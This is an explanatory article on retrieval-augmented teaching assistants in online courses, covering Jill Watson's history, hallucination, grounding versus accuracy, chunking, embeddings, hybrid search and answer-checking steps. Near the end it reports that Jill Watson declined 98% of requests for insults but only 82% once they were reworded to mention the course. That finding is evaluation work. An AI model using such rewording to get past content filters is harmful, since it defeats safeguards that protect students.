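# Retrieval-augmented teaching assistants in online courses: accuracy, grounding in course materials and teacher presence

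## What these assistants are and why online courses use them

A retrieval-augmented teaching assistant, or course assistant, is a chatbot that answers students' questions about one course. For each question, the software finds relevant passages in materials the instructor has approved, such as the syllabus, the textbook and the lecture transcripts. It gives those passages to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which writes the reply. Students usually reach the assistant through the course's forum or its learning management system (LMS), the website that holds the course's materials, assignments, quizzes and discussions.

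The best-documented example is Jill Watson, which the computer scientist Ashok Goel and his laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) have run in online courses since 2016. They have rebuilt it several times, for reasons that explain much of how current course assistants work.

### More questions than the staff can answer

In an asynchronous course, students watch lectures and do their work on their own schedules, and the discussion forum takes the place of the classroom. Goel's course on knowledge-based AI belongs to Georgia Tech's online master's degree in computer science. In 2016 he estimated that his 300 or so students posted roughly 10,000 messages each time he taught it, according to Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant*. He had eight human teaching assistants. The students lived across a dozen time zones and sent questions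 at all hours, Goel recalled in ASME's *Robot Teachers Transform Education*.

Class size explains only part of the volume of forum posts. In *Jill Watson*, Goel and Polepeddi (2018) counted more than 12,000 forum contributions from the online section in fall 2016 and fewer than 2,000 from the campus section. The online section had three times as many students, so on average each online student posted about twice as much as a campus student.

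Many of these questions recur every term, such as how long an assignment should be, which software libraries students may use and how far they may collaborate. Goel observed that a larger class produces more questions but hardly any new ones, which makes automation attractive. Some courses also have no teaching assistants. Goel and Polepeddi describe one such course, a free introduction to computing with more than 40,000 registered students. At one assistant for every 50 students, it would have needed 800, more than all of Georgia Tech's other computing classes employed together.

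### Three versions of Jill Watson

For the 2016 version, Goel's group collected the questions students had asked since the course began, along with the staff's replies, and sorted them into categories. Software from IBM's Watson platform assigned each new question to a category and retrieved a stored answer. The program returned that answer only if its confidence in the classification exceeded 97%, which is not the same as being right 97% of the time. It checked the forum every 15 minutes between 9 a.m. and 11 p.m., hours the developers chose partly to mimic those of human assistants. Students did not learn until late April that one of their teaching assistants was a program.

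Early answers were often irrelevant. When one student wanted to organise a meet-up to go over the video lessons, the program recommended a textbook to supplement them, because the keywords matched. Staff checked every answer before it was posted until March 2016, when they let the program post without review. By then it answered only a small share of questions, almost always correctly. Because it relied on a library of old answers, it could not answer questions that nobody had asked before.

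The 2019 version worked from course documents instead. It was built on BERT, an open-source language model from Google (Goel, 2024, *The Return of Jill Watson*). People first put the syllabus into tables listing each assignment's due date, weight and submission rules. The software then worked out which assignment a question concerned and which fact the student wanted, and looked up that entry. Goel (2020), in *AI-Powered Learning*, reported that the share of forum questions Jill Watson could answer rose from about 20% in spring 2017 to over 96% in fall 2019, and the share of those it answered correctly rose from about 80% to over 86%. Some of that gain may be due to a change in what students asked. Goel noted that staff had become better at managing expectations, so students asked more questions of the kind the system could handle.

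Each new course still needed its own tables and trained classifier. In *Agent Smith*, Goel, Sikka and Gregori (2021) automated part of this work by filling question templates with course terms, which produced 24,587 practice questions for a single course. They estimated that this cut the time needed to build an assistant from around 500 hours in 2016 to around 25, though Goel had earlier put the 2016 figure at about 1,500. By the time the group turned to ChatGPT, it had used Jill Watson in more than 40 online classes with over 12,000 students, according to AI-ALOE, the national research institute for adult and online learning that supports the project.

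ChatGPT could hold a conversation and write about almost any topic, but it could also make false statements. *Georgia Tech Is Trying to Keep a ChatGPT-Powered Teaching Assistant From 'Hallucinating'* (Young, 2023) describes the assistant's first trials in three summer courses. In one test, the chatbot cited and summarised a book that does not exist, although the answer carried a low-confidence warning. Sandeep Kakar, a research scientist on the project, told Young that he sometimes woke at three in the morning worrying that a student would ask for an assignment's due date and ChatGPT would make one up.

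The group responded by combining ChatGPT with retrieval. In *Jill Watson*, Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024) describe a version that needs no training for a new course. The instructor supplies PDF files, and the program finds relevant passages and instructs ChatGPT to answer only from them, citing document and page. On 150 questions about a course's syllabus, electronic textbook and video transcripts, 76.7% of the new version's answers passed, compared with 26% of the older version's. Much of that gap arose because the older system covered only course logistics.

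*How Do Students Interact with an LLM-powered Virtual Teaching Assistant* (2024) reports that from fall 2023 the new version ran as a private chat inside the LMS, at Georgia Tech and in an English course at a community college. In *Guidelines for Designing AI Technologies to Support Adult Learning*, Reddig, Morris and colleagues (2026) describe a later version that retrieves images as well as text from instructor-approved materials and handles questions in text or audio.

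### Why language models hallucinate, and what retrieval adds

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer prompts. It writes an answer by choosing each word according to how probable it is after the words so far. The result is fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers use the term hallucination for a statement that a model presents as fact without support in its sources.

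*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn grammar and spelling because they follow patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The paper proves that this stage leads to errors on such facts even if the training text contains no mistakes. Its central result compares the model's rate of generating errors with its error rate when its own probabilities are used to sort a pool of statements, half valid and half false. The first rate is at least about twice the second. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

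The second stage should teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

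Newer models decline to answer far more readily. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that figure for a Google model on a factual test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The firm normally calculates the rate over the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not over all questions, so a low figure means that the model mostly declined to answer those questions instead of giving false answers. Consistency also matters in a class where hundreds of people ask the same thing. On a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time, the best score was 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

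However, even a better model still needs the course documents. An assignment deadline is arbitrary, and the instructor may have set it last week. Without the syllabus, an ordinary chatbot can only guess the date or decline to give one, and an ideal chatbot would always decline.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies facts the language model lacks by finding passages relevant to the question and giving them to the model to answer from. When a deadline changes, the instructor can update the assistant by replacing a document, without changing the model.

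The alternative is to retrain the model on the course, so that the content becomes part of the model itself. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared these approaches using multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which their models had never seen. With four options per question, chance alone gives 25%. One small model, Llama2-7B, scored:

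| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 28% |
| Further training on the raw text | 33% |
| Retrieved passages | 67% |
| Training on question-and-answer pairs about the events | 83% |

Retraining gave the best results, but only when the model was trained on thousands of questions about the same events and in the same format as the test, which few courses could do. Training it on the text alone, which an instructor could do with a folder of lecture notes, barely helped.

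Retraining a model on a realistic amount of course material seems to teach it style more than facts. In *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained two small models on 360 exercises and solutions from an engineering course. The models' answers moved closer to the course's wording and layout, but the researchers caution that their measures do not show whether the mathematics improved. A course could use retraining for style and retrieval for facts.

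*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that if the search retrieves the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. The model will also quote the right passage when it is out of date.

### Grounded and accurate answers

An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support every claim in it. It is accurate if it is correct for this course now. An answer can have one of these properties without the other. For example, Taneja and colleagues print a real reply from Jill Watson that gives a project's due date as a Monday in September 2023, with the source "Syllabus, Page 13". If the instructor had later posted an announcement moving the deadline to Wednesday, the assistant could have answered in four ways.

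| | Grounded: a retrieved passage supports the answer | Ungrounded: no retrieved passage supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate: "Wednesday"** | The search found the announcement, and the reply cites it. | The model produced the right day by luck. The student has nothing to check it against. |
| **Inaccurate: "Monday"** | The search found only the syllabus, and the reply repeats it faithfully. | The model guessed, and the guess was wrong. |

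The reply "Monday" is grounded but wrong, which makes the error hard for anyone running a course assistant to detect. A student who opens page 13 will find that it agrees with the reply, and any automatic comparison of the reply with its source will also show a match. Only someone who knows about the announcement can catch the mistake. Here the student loses two days. If the instructor had moved the deadline earlier instead, the mistake could have hurt the student's grade.

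The ungrounded answer "Wednesday" is accurate, but the same process may produce a wrong day for the next assignment. Adding a citation does not necessarily make an answer grounded. For example, "Wednesday (Syllabus, Page 13)" cites a real page that contradicts the answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, calls such answers misgrounded and describes them as potentially more dangerous than outright inventions because they are harder to spot.

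Studies outside education have found both kinds of mismatch. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) examined sentences from answers that were at least partly correct. For nearly half of these sentences, it found no support in either the retrieved documents or the model's training text, though its tracing method may have missed support for some of them. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about long conversations. One system's answers were fully grounded 82.3% of the time, but both correct and fully grounded only 73.6% of the time. Some of the gap comes from grounded answers that were incomplete, such as lists with missing items.

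People define "hallucination" differently, which blurs this distinction. The legal study counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination, which would include the grounded "Monday". Under the narrower definition, a hallucination is a statement the sources don't support, so "Monday" doesn't count. A supplier using that definition can advertise a system as free of hallucinations even if it sends students the wrong date. The legal study found a similar gap in LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

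### What the developers promise

Georgia Tech makes two main claims for Jill Watson, and makers of other course assistants can expect instructors to ask about both. The first is that its answers stay within the material the instructor approved. Georgia Tech says the system answers only when it has enough verified course material. Otherwise, it should refuse by telling the student that the materials do not contain the answer. When a student asked for a homework grading rubric, Jill Watson replied that its context did not include one and suggested checking the learning management system or asking the instructor. Staying within the materials keeps answers grounded, but their accuracy also depends on the instructor keeping those materials up to date.

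The other claim, which came later, is that the assistants increase students' sense of being taught. *Jill Watson's Terrific Twos* (Tate, 2018) reports that Goel's group built the first version to free human assistants from repetitive work, and then noticed that students were more engaged. By 2024 Goel described the project's goal as enhancing teaching presence, the design, facilitation and direct instruction that students perceive in a course. Georgia Tech calls the current version the first documented chatbot to do so for adults learning online. The *Jill Watson* page of Georgia Tech's Design Intelligence Laboratory also credits the system with better grades and retention.

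These accounts come from the system's developers, and of the two claims, the one about teaching presence is much harder to check. Anyone with the documents can compare a reply with its source. Finding out whether a chatbot makes students feel a stronger teaching presence requires asking them and comparing their answers with those of similar students who did not use it.

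## Preparing the approved materials and finding passages in them

A course assistant can keep to the approved materials only if its search finds the right passages. Taneja and colleagues had human annotators review the answers that failed in the 150-question test of Jill Watson. The annotators suspected that 57% of the failures began with the search returning irrelevant text to the language model.

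Most of the work happens before any student asks a question. The builder selects documents, extracts and cleans their text, and cuts it into passages, short stretches of text that the software stores and retrieves as a unit. The builder then labels each passage and computes its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. When a student asks a question, the software ranks the passages by how closely they match it.

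### Selecting documents

The syllabus, assignment instructions, slides and readings are the obvious materials to include. Recorded lectures are worth transcribing too, since lecturers explain things that their slides leave out. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (O'Regan and Kokaram, 2026) describes an assistant for a master's course at Trinity College Dublin that used slides, announcements, program scripts and lecture transcripts. O'Regan and Kokaram made the transcripts with OpenAI's Whisper because it seemed to do better than the transcription built into Microsoft Teams. They added material two to four times a week, and each update took about an hour.

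Gaps in the collection can matter more than the search method. In *CHSR-RRF*, Ateya, Ndum and colleagues (2026) describe a search system they built for Cameroon's secondary-school exams. They examined the 36 test questions in its five weakest categories and attributed the weak results on 21 of them to gaps in the collection, mostly subjects with almost no material, and on only five to the design of the search.

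Some documents, such as the solutions to a current assignment, should be kept out of the collection, because a student's question can retrieve them and telling the language model to keep them secret is a weak safeguard. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a business-school assistant that offers practice quizzes but keeps the answer keys on the server until the student answers or skips the question.

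Students' forum posts may contain personal details or wrong answers, but an instructor can still use the questions. In *RAGent*, Vetluzhskikh and Alam describe an assistant at the University of Maryland that saves course questions it cannot answer. An instructor writes the answers, and the software adds each question and answer to the collection. Someone should remove names and other personal details first.

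An instructor may have permission to assign a textbook chapter but not to upload it to a company's servers. Shapiro and Lindemann run CourseChat on the university's own machines, partly to keep textbooks and student conversations on campus. Even then, a textbook's licence must allow the university to copy it into a searchable collection.

CourseChat also leaves out navigation pages and placeholders, and it gives priority to lectures and readings over generated study aids such as flashcards. Last year's syllabus should be left out too, since its old dates can end up in answers.

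Some material is suitable only later in the term. Vetluzhskikh and Alam plan a rule that would limit RAGent's search in week N to material from weeks 1 to N−1 and documents that apply all term. This would keep answers from relying on methods the class has not yet covered. It would also exclude the current week's lecture, which many students will ask about.

### Extracting and cleaning the text

Jill Watson extracts the text of the instructor's PDF files with an Adobe service. The extracted text contains stray spaces, odd characters and badly formatted tables, so the software uses ChatGPT to write a clean version. This helps the search, but ChatGPT could change a date when it rewrites a table of deadlines. Jill Watson stores the original text beside the clean version, so an instructor can compare the two, starting with dates and grade weights.

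Scanned books need optical character recognition, which turns images of pages into text. The CourseChat team does this on a separate computer and reviews the pages before adding them. Shapiro and Lindemann warn that the numbers in scanned tables and formulas need a further check.

Poorly cleaned text can make retrieval fail. Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts*, tested a small system on 13 theses. When they asked for basic facts such as the author, title and supervisors, the median retrieval score was zero however they split the text. They point to leftover text from the opening pages, including the rows of dots in tables of contents, that cleaning had not removed. Long syllabuses and course handbooks have similar clutter.

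Formulas and languages other than English can also make passages harder to find. In the Cameroon system, keyword search split formulas such as "KE = 1/2 mv²" at the operators, and an index built for English found no matches for two questions in French. After Ateya and colleagues standardised the notation, the system found 22% of the expected material for formula questions, compared with 5% in an earlier test. The two tests used different search settings and sets of questions, so the new notation may not explain the whole difference.

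### Cutting the text into passages

Long passages give the language model more context but may include irrelevant text, while short passages are easier to match to a question but may leave out a sentence needed to understand them. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a compromise in which the software searches short passages and then gives the model a longer stretch of text around each match.

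Jill Watson divides each page into paragraphs and groups them into passages of at least 500 characters, or roughly 90 to 100 words. Neighbouring passages overlap by 50%, so text at the edge of one passage also appears inside the next. RAGent uses passages of about 1,000 characters that overlap by 200 characters.

Recent tests give little support for overlap. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani and Moslonka (2026) found no measurable gain from 10–20% overlap on questions about Wikipedia articles. On chemistry texts, *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) reports that average retrieval scores fell as overlap increased, although some of the best setups used a little. Overlap also multiplies the number of passages by 1/(1 − r), where r is the share of overlap, so 20% overlap produces 1.25 times as many passages and Jill Watson's 50% produces twice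 as many.

Neither result shows whether overlap would help Jill Watson, which uses a different search method and much shorter documents than an encyclopaedia. Doubling the number of passages would also add little storage or computation for a single course. A builder could start without overlap and add it if the assistant misses answers to test questions because those answers are split between passages.

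Simple ways of dividing the materials into passages also work well. Bennani and Moslonka got better results by cutting between sentences than by cutting at a fixed length. Merging neighbouring sentences with similar meanings did no better unless the model received a great deal of text. Kreileder and colleagues found that grouping sentences by meaning did not consistently improve on simpler methods. Slide decks divide naturally into individual slides. O'Regan and Kokaram kept their software's default settings, which let the assistant cite individual slides.

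### Labelling each passage

Every passage needs a label giving its document, page and date. The document and page let the assistant cite its source, and the date helps the builder find and replace old material. RAGent also records the passage's position in the file. For a lecture transcript, the label gives the time in the recording instead of a page number. *ALIVE* (2025), a system for asking questions about lecture videos, indexes its recordings this way.

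Labels can also restore context that is lost when a document is cut into passages. A passage that reads "It counts for 15% of the grade" is useless if the assignment is named only in the previous passage. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) identifies this loss of titles, authors and section headings as a basic weakness of searching by passage. Jill Watson's software uses ChatGPT to write a two- or three-word heading for each passage and puts it in front of the text before computing the embedding. A builder could also add the document's title and section without using a language model.

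A search that relies on labels misses passages that lack them. In the Cameroon collection, 27% of passages had no year and 63% had no exam type. The software had also labelled marking schemes as ordinary solutions, so a search for marking schemes found none.

### Computing embeddings

Jill Watson computes embeddings with Dense Passage Retrieval, a pair of models that embed questions and passages separately. Their developers trained them on questions paired with passages, so that a question and the passage that answers it get similar embeddings even if they share few words. The software computes the passage embeddings once and stores them. A builder who later switches to another embedding model must recompute them all.

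Jill Watson has two embeddings for each passage, one for the clean text and one for a summary written by ChatGPT. The summary helps when related facts are on different lines. Suppose a syllabus has the heading "Midterm exam", then several lines about its format and permitted notes, and finally "16 October, 9 a.m." on its own line. A person can tell from the layout that the date belongs to the exam, but no sentence in the passage connects the two, and the passage's embedding mixes the date with everything else on the page. A summary such as "The midterm exam is on 16 October at 9 a.m." puts the exam and its date in one sentence, so its embedding is closer to that of the question "When is the midterm?"

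The software compares the question with both embeddings and uses the higher score. It then gives the language model the clean text, not the summary. A mistake in the summary, such as a wrong date, can therefore affect which passages the search finds but does not reach the model. Taneja and colleagues say the summaries helped but report no test without them. The summaries require an extra request to ChatGPT for every passage, on top of those for the heading and the clean text.

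The choice of embedding model may matter more than how the builder splits the text, as it did in *Chunk Twice, Embed Once*. The best model also depends on the documents. In *The Fusion Tax* (2026), which compared several models on seven document collections, a model from 2025 came first on four but did worse than an older family of models on the other three. Builders should therefore compare models on questions from their own course.

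### Completing follow-up questions

Students in a conversation ask things like "When is it due?" A search for those words could return any deadline in the course. Before searching, Jill Watson sends the question and the earlier messages to ChatGPT to fill in the missing details. If the student has been asking about Assignment 2, Jill Watson searches for "When is Assignment 2 due?"

The instructions to ChatGPT include three example questions. One needs no change, one has a word to replace, such as "it", and one leaves something out. For instance, "When did he start?", asked after "John started reading a book", doesn't say what he started doing. Taneja and colleagues found such examples extremely useful, especially for questions that leave something out.

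This step can make a large difference. Shapiro and Lindemann tested CourseChat on 20 prepared conversations per course, which together contained 60 follow-up questions. In five courses, the old software identified the intended topic in 23–40% of follow-ups, while a new version using the same language model to write the answers did so in 90–100%. The old version was tested on this step alone and the new one as a full system, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

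CourseChat may identify the topic of a message but still not find a useful passage. For 93 of the 400 messages in the five courses, it found no passage that met its standard, though in 12 of these cases it did not search outside a module, by design. When a follow-up could refer to several things, CourseChat asks the student which one they mean.

### Ranking passages by cosine similarity

The software computes an embedding for the completed question and compares it with those of the stored passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If each list of numbers gives the direction of an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. For a question q and a passage p with n numbers each:

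cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

The top of the fraction is the sum of each number in one list times its partner in the other. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their directions affect the score. Two arrows pointing the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Each RAGent embedding has 1,536 numbers, none with a simple meaning. The example below uses two invented numbers per text. The first measures how much the text concerns Assignment 2, and the second measures how much it concerns dates and times. The question "When is Assignment 2 due?" has the embedding (4, 3), which can be drawn as an arrow of length 5.

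| Passage | Invented embedding | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assignment 2 is due on 9 October." | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| "Assignment 2 compares two search methods." | (5, 0) | (20 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.80 |
| "Office hours are on Tuesdays at 3 p.m." | (0, 5) | (0 + 15) / (5 × 5) | 0.60 |

The right passage comes first, but the other two also score well above zero. A ranking always has a top passage, even when the collection contains no answer. RAGent therefore treats a question as answerable only if its best passage scores at least 0.78. In the invented example above, the second passage would meet this threshold even though it doesn't answer the question. A builder needs to set the threshold by testing it on real questions, and set it again after changing the embedding model.

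Jill Watson keeps the 20 highest-ranking passages and gives them to ChatGPT five at a time, moving on to the next five if the previous five do not contain an answer.

### Searching by meaning, by keyword or both

Embeddings can miss exact names, dates and technical terms. *Cognis* (2026) explains that embeddings give similar numbers to different words with related meanings. In a course, "Assignment 2" and "Assignment 3" are a likely example, and confusing them gives a student the wrong deadline.

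Keyword search is good at finding specific terms, such as assignment names, error messages and the names of software functions. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and longer passages lose some of their score. Keyword search does less well when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026) gives an example from physics, where "beam-induced background" and "backgrounds from muon decays" describe the same thing. Similarly, a student may ask about "handing in late" when the syllabus has a "submission policy".

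Hybrid search runs both methods and merges their rankings, usually by reciprocal rank fusion. Each passage receives 1/(60 + its rank) from each list it appears in, and the software adds these scores. A passage ranked third in both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.032, while one ranked first in one list and absent from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The method therefore favours passages that both searches find. It uses only ranks, so it works even when the two searches score passages on different scales.

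Adding keyword search usually brings modest gains. *PILLAR* (2026) cites a test by the AI company Anthropic in which it cut the rate of failure to retrieve the right material in the top 20 results from 3.7% to 2.9%. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) found that it improved results for all five embedding models it compared, and helped the weaker ones most. In the Cameroon tests, adding keyword search raised a ranking score from 0.49 to 0.55 out of 1, but also raised the share of results from the wrong subject or level from 10% to 17%.

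Hybrid search is a sensible default for a course, because students ask about assignments by name and also about ideas they can only describe in their own words. Searching by meaning alone may be enough for an assistant that handles only conceptual questions.

Many systems then add reranking, in which a second model reads the question together with each of the top passages and reorders them. This can catch distinctions that are missed when comparing separate embeddings of the question and passage, but it is too slow to run on the whole collection. CourseChat, the Trinity assistant and the course assistant in *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) all rerank, though how much this helps is not reported for any of them. *PILLAR* cites Microsoft documentation reporting that hybrid search with reranking did best in most tests, but Microsoft sells such a service. Ateya and colleagues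 saw no improvement from a reranker that followed fixed rules instead of using a model.

More elaborate searches do not always work better. A team in a retrieval competition had a language model write imaginary answers, then searched for passages resembling them. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports no clear benefit from this method over plain hybrid search.

### Putting whole documents in the prompt

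Current language models can process a syllabus, and often a whole textbook, in a single prompt, so a builder could skip the search. Skipping it works best when an answer depends on many parts of a document. Taneja and colleagues acknowledge that Jill Watson cannot answer a request such as "Summarize chapter 15" unless the chapter contains its own summary, because the model receives only a few passages.

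Banerjee and colleagues studied questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. They found that similarity search was much better at finding one of the relevant passages than at finding all of them. A student who asks which assignments fall in the same week as an exam could run into the same problem. However, the study's comparison of search with long prompts gave the prompts an advantage, because they always contained the right articles along with 20 others, while the search had to find its evidence among 609.

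Extra text can also distract a model. Bennani and Moslonka found that one small model's answer quality held steady up to about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and was 4–5% lower at 10,000. In *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026), raising the token limit from 4,096 to 60,000 barely changed the answer score (0.317 to 0.323), but the model's accuracy in declining questions it could not answer fell from 94% to 84%. The size of this effect depends on the model, so a builder using a stronger one should measure it again.

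*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that long prompts suit evidence spread across documents, while retrieval suits evidence confined to a few places. Since a course has both kinds of evidence, a teaching assistant can include the syllabus and schedule in every prompt, because they are short and students often ask about them, and search the textbook and transcripts. The order of the retrieved passages also matters. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that got better results by keeping passages in their original order than by supplying the full document.

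### When the most similar passage is not the one a teacher would choose

A passage can resemble a student's question without containing the kind of answer the student needs. Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026), in *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, tested this on 195 questions that 24 students had asked over three weeks in a French-language database course. The instructor labelled each question with the concepts it involved and what the student wanted, such as a definition, an explanation or a comparison. These labels determined the type of passage a proper answer required. The researchers then searched with the student's own words, using embeddings alone, and checked whether the required passage was among the top 15 results.

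It was there in 62.6% of cases, but the rate varied widely with the kind of question.

| What the student wanted | Share of real questions | Required passage in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | 27% | 89.1% |
| An explanation | 44% | 58.2% |
| A comparison | 6% | 14.3% |

The search did best on questions asking for definitions, but students asked for explanations more often. Brisson and colleagues argue that it fails on comparison questions because the right passage is about how two particular concepts relate, and the embedding of a single question does not capture that relation.

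The test was strict because a passage of another type might still have contained enough for a correct answer. The researchers did not grade any answers or report results for keyword search or reranking, either of which might have found more.

One system identifies the type of question and the concept it concerns, then retrieves passages by their labels instead of using similarity search. The instructor rewrote the course pages so that every section has a type, such as definition, rule or comparison, and belongs to one of 43 concepts. For "What is a natural key?", the system retrieves the definitions of a natural key and of the broader concept "key". It also adds a note distinguishing natural keys from business keys, which students often confuse. If the required passage does not exist, the system asks the student to rephrase the question.

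The system is weakest at recognising what the student wants. It uses fixed rules based on signal words and concept names, which gave no result for 133 of the 195 questions. This was correct for 37 of them, which were social messages or outside the course. When the rules did identify a type and concept, they were right 73% of the time. They recognised only 9% of requests for an explanation.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, doing the same job, gave a result for about 95% of questions, and 60% of the pairs it identified were right. It got 64% of questions entirely right, compared with 36% for the rules. Using the rules first and Gemini for the rest did worse than Gemini alone. This model is now old, so a current one would probably do better. An instructor who likes this design could keep the labelled passages and let a language model classify the questions. Rewriting the course materials takes more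 work, and it suits a course built around clear concepts better than one built around proofs or programming.

### Limiting the search by course and module

Simpler labels can also narrow a search. CourseChat serves six course offerings with one language model but keeps a separate collection for each. Even two sections of the same course have separate collections, because their instructors may set different readings and deadlines. A link in the LMS opens the assistant for a whole course or one module. When it is opened for a module, the software searches only passages with that module's label. Shapiro and Lindemann checked 480 messages across the six offerings, and the search stayed within its limits every time.

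The team assigns each lecture to a module by hand instead of relying on file names. It also records modules and textbook chapters separately, because module 3 of a course may not cover chapter 3 of the book.

The software should apply such filters before it ranks passages. Ateya and colleagues compared both orders on 61 questions, retrieving eight passages for each. With no filter, 76% of the results came from the wrong subject or level. Filtering first cut this to 17%, while filtering afterwards left no results for any question. Since 24% of the unfiltered results came from the right subject and level, some should have remained, so the later filter may also have removed valid passages. But even a filter that removed only the wrong passages would have to choose among the eight already retrieved, and all of those could be from the wrong level.

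Filters can also be too narrow. The Cameroon system allowed only one subject per search, which blocked questions that covered several. A student comparing topics from modules 3 and 7 would have the same problem with an assistant that searches only one module. When CourseChat finds nothing in the selected module, it can extend the search to the rest of the course and tell the student it has done so, but it never searches another course.

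## Keeping each answer within the retrieved passages

Retrieval controls which passages a language model receives, but the model can still answer from what it learned in training. If a student asks what recursion is, it could give a definition that doesn't come from the textbook passage in its prompt. The main safeguard is an instruction to stay within the passages. Jill Watson's prompt tells ChatGPT to use and rephrase only the supplied text, to say it doesn't know if that text doesn't answer the question, and to cite the document and page.

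### How well models follow the instruction

Models closely follow an instruction to answer only from the provided text when the answer is a short fact. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave 125 factual questions to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well its words matched the correct one. The models averaged 0.299 when the prompt contained no facts and allowed them to use their own knowledge. They averaged 0.035 when the prompt again contained no facts but told them to answer only from the provided facts. The instruction suppressed most, but not all, of what they could have answered from training. The two prompts also asked for different answer formats, which may explain part of the gap.

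Explanations are harder to keep within the passages. In *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) gave six older models 90 popular programming questions, along with passages from one of three textbooks. They prompted the models to combine the most relevant passages into an explanation and cite a page for every statement. They then split each explanation into clauses and measured the share that closely matched a clause in the textbook. The median share ranged from 22% to 40% across the models. This measure relies on embeddings and can miss supported clauses, but some material was clearly added. For example, when asked how to read a file in the programming language Pharo, GPT-4o recommended a text converter that the textbook never mentions.

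Sovrano and Bacchelli argue that an explanation has to answer several unspoken questions as well as the one the student typed. A student who asks what dependency injection is may also need to know what a dependency is. An ordinary search finds passages only for the typed question, so the model fills in the background from its training. Searching for passages on up to five of the unspoken questions as well raised the share of matching clauses by 34% on average, but the best model's median was still only about 55%. Newer models may do better, but grounded explanations still require retrieving the background as well as the answer.

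### Jill Watson's answering procedure

Jill Watson surrounds the instruction with several checks. Once ChatGPT has filled in any details missing from the question, Taneja and colleagues describe these steps:

1. ChatGPT sorts the question by type. Questions about the course go on to step 2. ChatGPT answers questions about Jill Watson from a written description of the system, and it returns greetings. Anything else gets a fixed message asking the student to rephrase.
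2. The software takes the 20 best-matching passages and divides them into four batches of five, starting with the best.
3. ChatGPT drafts an answer from the first batch or refuses. Its prompt includes the earlier messages and the current date, time and week, so it can work out what "next week" means.
4. ChatGPT classifies its own draft. A draft counts as a refusal if it reports that the information is missing or suggests contacting the staff. After a refusal, the software goes back to step 3 with the next batch.
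5. When a draft counts as an answer, ChatGPT runs an entailment check, a test of whether the five passages logically support the draft.
6. The student receives the answer with its document and page. If the entailment check failed, the reply begins with a warning that confidence in it is low and that the student should verify it. The warning does not block the answer.

A separate filter screens questions and replies for abusive or dangerous content.

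Taneja and colleagues print Jill Watson's replies to the two questions below. The steps in between follow from their algorithm, assuming the first batch contained the project's due date.

| Step | "When is Mini-Project 2 due?" | "What is the grading rubric for HW1?" |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Course question | Course question |
| First batch | Includes the syllabus passage about the project | Contains no rubric |
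| First draft | Gives the due date and time, where to submit the code and the report, and how the grade is split | Refuses |
| Other batches | Not needed | ChatGPT refuses three more times |
| Entailment check | Passes | Does not run, since there is no answer to check |
| Reply | The answer, with "Source: Syllabus, Page 13" | The context does not provide the rubric, so the student should look in the LMS or ask the instructor |

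Counting the request that completes the question, an answer found in the first batch takes five requests to ChatGPT and a refusal takes ten. Only an answer found in the last batch takes more requests than a refusal, because it also needs the entailment check. The rubric reply comes from the first version used in class, which did not yet have the warnings or citations.

Sorting checks only whether a question looks like a course question. Taneja and colleagues acknowledge that it may reject relevant questions, and it can also let unsuitable ones through. Jill Watson declined 98% of requests for insults, but only 82% after the researchers reworded them to mention the course.

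### Refusing, and trying the next batch

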